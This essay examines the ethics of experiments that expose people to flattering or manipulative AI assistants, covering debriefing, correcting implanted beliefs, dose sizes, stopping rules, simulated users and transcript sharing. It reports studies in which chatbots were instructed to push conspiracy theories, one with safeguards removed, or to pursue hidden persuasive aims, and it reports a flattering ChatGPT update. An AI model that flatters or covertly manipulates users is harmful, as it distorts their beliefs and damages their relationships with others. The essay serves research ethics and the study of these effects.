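Cheng and colleagues recruited people using four mild example conflicts, which they chose to limit distress, discourage sensitive disclosures and avoid setting off harmful acts in real life. In these examples, someone had gone to an ex's art show without telling their partner, told a friend's crush about the friend's feelings, left a sibling out of a small party, or talked about a new relationship to a friend going through a break-up. The researchers told the model never to ask for identifying information and to offer to skip sensitive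 topics. They also told it not to suggest any action unprompted, which gave some protection to the other person in the conflict as well.

These choices limit what we can learn from the results. We can't tell from a quarrel about a party invitation how flattery would affect someone who is frightening their partner, and Cheng and colleagues expect commercial models to have worse effects in more serious cases.

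Teng and colleagues told participants to expect eight rounds lasting about 55 minutes in total, and a three-minute questionnaire two weeks later. They did not mention that the chatbot would try to change participants' moral judgements. Revealing this straight after the first session would have spoiled the follow-up, so some delay was reasonable. The University of Hong Kong's ethics committee approved the study, and the researchers may have explained its purpose later, but neither their paper nor its supplement describes a debriefing. Six people never answered the follow-up, so an explanation at the end of that questionnaire would have missed them.

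Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they invented everything that participants could support or buy. They also stopped participants from leaving the browser window so they couldn't look up the charities. This requires more deception than a study of real petitions, but it leaves less to correct afterward. Someone who quits before the debriefing cannot buy a supplement that doesn't exist, but someone who quits after hearing invented evidence for a real conspiracy theory may go on believing it.

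Researchers can also collect data during a debriefing. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), they revealed a chatbot's hidden strategies in stages during an interview, to hear how participants had understood the chatbot before learning about those strategies. They then explained everything and let participants withdraw their data.

### Does correction work?

Costello and colleagues corrected participants in two steps. Participants first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood this. They then talked to a new copy of GPT-4o that had been given the earlier conversation and told to rebut each false claim. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour started at 49 out of 100, rose to 99 after the first conversation, and fell to 10 after the correction.

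| Belief from 0 to 100, people persuaded towards the conspiracy | Study 1, safeguards removed from the AI | Study 2, ordinary GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Change after persuasion | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| Change after correction | −19.2 | −15.4 |
| Final belief compared with the start | −5.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the correction more than undid the harm. (The columns do not add up exactly because the researchers adjusted some figures for initial belief.) This is the best evidence so far that researchers can reverse a persuasive AI's effects, but it has several gaps.

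The researchers measured belief only once after the correction, within minutes. People who have just confirmed that an AI probably misled them may be embarrassed to say they still believe it. The effects of persuasion and correction could also fade at different rates. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI's effect on policy opinions shrank to 14% of its original size over several months. If participants in Study 1 kept 14% of the original persuasion but only 5% of the correction, they would be about 0.9 points above where they started (1.9 − 1.0). If they kept 14% of both, they would be 0.8 points below.

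An average below the starting point can also include people who remain well above it, and the correction covered only part of the harm. In Study 1, belief in other conspiracy theories and trust in AI also rose after the persuasive conversation, but Costello and colleagues did not measure either again after the correction. The correction also left people worse off than those whose AI had argued against the conspiracy from the start, who ended Study 1 12.1 points below their initial belief.

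Flattery may be harder to correct than a false claim about aircraft, because when an assistant tells the user that cancelling on a friend was reasonable, a second assistant has no invented fact to rebut. People can also keep a belief after learning that its basis was false. In an experiment by Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), students tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received scores that the researchers had made up. Even after learning this, those with high scores still considered themselves better at the task. A fuller explanation, which described how first impressions can outlast their evidence, largely removed the effect.

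Cheng and colleagues explained the manipulation to participants but did not report whether they then became more willing to apologise. Future studies could easily check this by offering participants a balanced conversation after the debriefing and repeating the three questions about making amends.

Debriefing also conflicts with good measurement. The best outcome to measure is whether the user apologises in the following week, but to observe it, researchers have to leave the user uncorrected for that week, while the friend is waiting. Researchers could instead ask participants to write a message to the friend and click "send". They would record the decision and hold the message until after the debriefing, when participants could change, send or delete it. Researchers could also recruit both friends and ask each for consent, although friends who are willing to join a study together are probably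 not in a bitter quarrel.

### When the model is already on sale

Public versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5 were about as affirming as Cheng and colleagues' assistant, so researchers could argue that a study like theirs adds little risk because participants can get the same flattery at home. The Common Rule supports a version of this argument, since a committee weighing a study's risks should exclude those of treatments that participants would receive anyway.

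Researchers are responsible for what a study's assistant does, even if a company sells something similar, because they decide which assistant each person gets, conceal its instructions and suspect that it is harmful. Relationship advice is a small share of what people ask assistants for, so most participants would probably not have received this treatment outside the study. Someone who joins a paid study might never have discussed a quarrel from two years ago with an AI if a researcher hadn't asked. A user at home can also switch to another assistant or ask a relative for a second opinion.

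A related problem is that minimal risk is defined by comparison with the risks of daily life. If everyone uses flattering assistants, flattery becomes one of those risks, and experiments with it become easier to approve. The standard would then loosen as products got worse. A committee could avoid this by using the daily life of someone with a reasonably safe product as its benchmark.

Some objections to experiments of this kind are nevertheless hard to defend. Across the 16 studies in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer et al., 2019), which included 5,873 people, participants often disapproved of randomly testing two policies against each other even when they would have accepted either policy for everyone without a test. A company that gives all its users an untested assistant takes a larger risk than one that first gives it to a few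 and measures its effects.

Researchers' suspicions can also be wrong, as the failed predictions in Conlon and Schwardmann's survey show. Doctors use the term *equipoise* for genuine uncertainty about which of two treatments is better, and usually require it before a trial. Early studies of flattery could meet that condition. Once several good experiments have found the same harm, another experiment that would only confirm it is much harder to justify.

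### The cost of not testing

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT more flattering, without testing it for sycophancy. Refusing to run experiments does not protect people from such products, and it leaves the effects unmeasured.

The harm a study causes can be roughly compared with the harm it might prevent. On the assumptions used earlier, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations on a million quarrels would mean about 40,000 fewer apologies. If a study leads to 40 fewer apologies but has a 1% chance of persuading a company to prevent that larger loss, it saves 400 apologies on average. At a chance of 0.1%, it would save as many apologies on average as it prevented.

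The comparison of harms and benefits depends on someone acting on the results. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred the flattering assistant, so a company may have a commercial reason to ignore the finding. The people who benefit are also not the ones who are put at risk. Unlike a participant, the friend cannot agree to take a small risk for the sake of future users without knowing about the study. This is a reason to keep harm to the friend close to zero, even when the total benefits seem to outweigh the total harms.

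### Reducing the exposure

Deactivation experiments don't introduce a harmful model, but they can hurt people who rely on the assistant for something important, so participants in a crisis need a way to get help. Researchers can also randomly give half of a group of existing users a version with less flattery while the other half keep their usual assistant, so that nobody gets anything the researchers expect to be worse. Such a study tests whether fixing the product would help, which is what developers most need to know. It can't show how either version compares with no assistant, and the "improved" version may have faults of its own.

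A weaker manipulation seems an obvious way to reduce harm. Costello and colleagues tried this by telling GPT-4o to promote conspiracy theories using only accurate information. Belief rose by 4.6 points instead of 11.9, and the researchers still learned that an AI can mislead people with selected truths. In their first study, they had used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, but the ordinary version turned out to be about as willing to promote conspiracies and about as persuasive. It would have been more cautious to start with the ordinary model and use the modified one only if the ordinary one refused.

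But milder doses can increase total harm, because smaller effects take more people to detect. Halving the effect size d quadruples the number of people needed in the exposed group (n = 15.7/d²). If the harm to each person is proportional to d, total harm is proportional to n × d = 15.7/d, so it doubles.

| Effect of the assistant (d) | People exposed | Total harm (people × d) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 230 | 60 |
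| 0.13 | 930 | 121 |
| 0.065 | 3,720 | 242 |

The number of friends affected also quadruples with each step. A mild dose is still better if serious harm happens only above some threshold, for instance if only strong flattery ever ends a friendship. Otherwise, researchers do better to give fewer people the full dose.

Researchers can also make the groups unequal. A study with 232 people in each of two groups is about as precise as one with 155 people using the harmful model and 464 in the other group. The unequal design exposes a third fewer people to the harmful model but requires 155 more participants in total. Also measuring participants' willingness to apologise before the conversation reduces the number needed in both groups.

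*Stopping rules* are criteria, set in advance, for ending a session or a whole study. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), people tried to provoke a model into producing stereotypes about their own social group. Researchers with training in counselling psychology watched for distress and could end a session. Participants could stop at any time and still receive full pay, and they had access to free counselling for a week. None reported lasting distress. An online study with hundreds of simultaneous chats would need software to flag distress and a person on call to respond.

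To stop a whole study early, researchers have to look at the results before everyone has taken part. Testing twice at the usual 5% threshold raises the chance of a false positive to about 8%. Using a 2.9% threshold both times brings it back to 5%. Early stopping works only if results arrive quickly. If a team recruits 800 people in a week and measures apologies a month later, everyone will have had the conversation before the first look at the results. Recruiting in waves would solve this but take longer.

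### Excluding vulnerable people

Many teams exclude people they consider vulnerable. For *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), researchers in Hong Kong screened out anyone who reported a mental or physical health condition or was undergoing treatment. They also used imaginary scenarios and gave participants the best answer to each one immediately afterwards.

Excluding the people most likely to suffer protects them during the study, but it also removes them from the results. Suppose an assistant's flattery lowers willingness to apologise by 0.1 standard deviations in most users and by 0.6 in the 5% who have a particular condition. A study that excludes the 5% will find 0.1, and a company may release the assistant to everyone on that basis, which would expose the excluded group to the larger effect without supervision.

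Health may also be a poor predictor of who is easily influenced. Costello and colleagues found that trust in AI was among the strongest predictors of larger changes in belief, while age, race, religiosity and political views did not reliably predict them. Researchers could let vulnerable people join, with clinical support, studies that remove or improve an assistant, but exclude them from studies that assign a worse one.

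### Simulated users

Using language models to simulate the users avoids harming participants and produces results within hours. The evidence on how well such simulations predict human reactions is mixed. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 simulate the participants of 70 survey experiments from the United States. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the 476 effects measured in the original studies. The correlation was about as high for unpublished experiments, which could not have been in GPT-4's training data. But GPT-4 tended to overestimate the size of the effects.

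Those experiments mostly involved reading a short text and answering questions. A conversation is harder to simulate because each reply affects the next. When Akbulut and colleagues generated artificial conversations about public policy, the manipulative model used manipulative cues more often than it did with real people. They attributed this to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. A simulated user also has nothing to lose by apologising, because it has no friend and no memory of the quarrel.

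Simulations are therefore useful before a human experiment, though they can't yet replace one. Researchers can use them to check whether an assistant ever encourages revenge, to drop versions that go badly wrong, and to decide which comparison is worth testing on people.

### Sharing the conversations

A study's transcripts can create risks after the study ends. Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example conversations from the nearly 19,000 in their experiments with debaters and fundraisers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that supported the research, does not let its researchers share transcripts with outsiders, partly because they often contain personal data. The other reason is that each conversation comes with a record of how far it changed someone's mind, so a developer could use the collection to train a more persuasive model.

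Other teams have made different choices. Anyone can browse the conversations from Costello and colleagues' first study online. The Hong Kong researchers published the instructions for their manipulative chatbots, arguing that openness helps other scientists and reveals little, since giving a chatbot a hidden aim had worked almost as well as more sophisticated strategies. This is a good argument for publishing short prompts, but a weaker one for publishing thousands of conversations labelled with their results, which are much harder for others to produce.

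Withholding transcripts makes research harder to check. Hackenburg and colleagues published the measures they calculated from the conversations, but not the transcripts. Outsiders can therefore repeat the statistics but can't check whether the software counted the factual claims correctly, and the explanation of why the AI won depends on those counts. Letting approved researchers analyse the transcripts on a secure computer, without taking copies, would allow such checks.

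Privacy is the stronger reason to withhold conversations about quarrels. Cheng and colleagues left the live conversations out of their public data to protect participants. Removing a participant's name would not be enough, because a friend who knows about a cancelled birthday dinner, for example, could recognise the story and read what the participant told the assistant about them.
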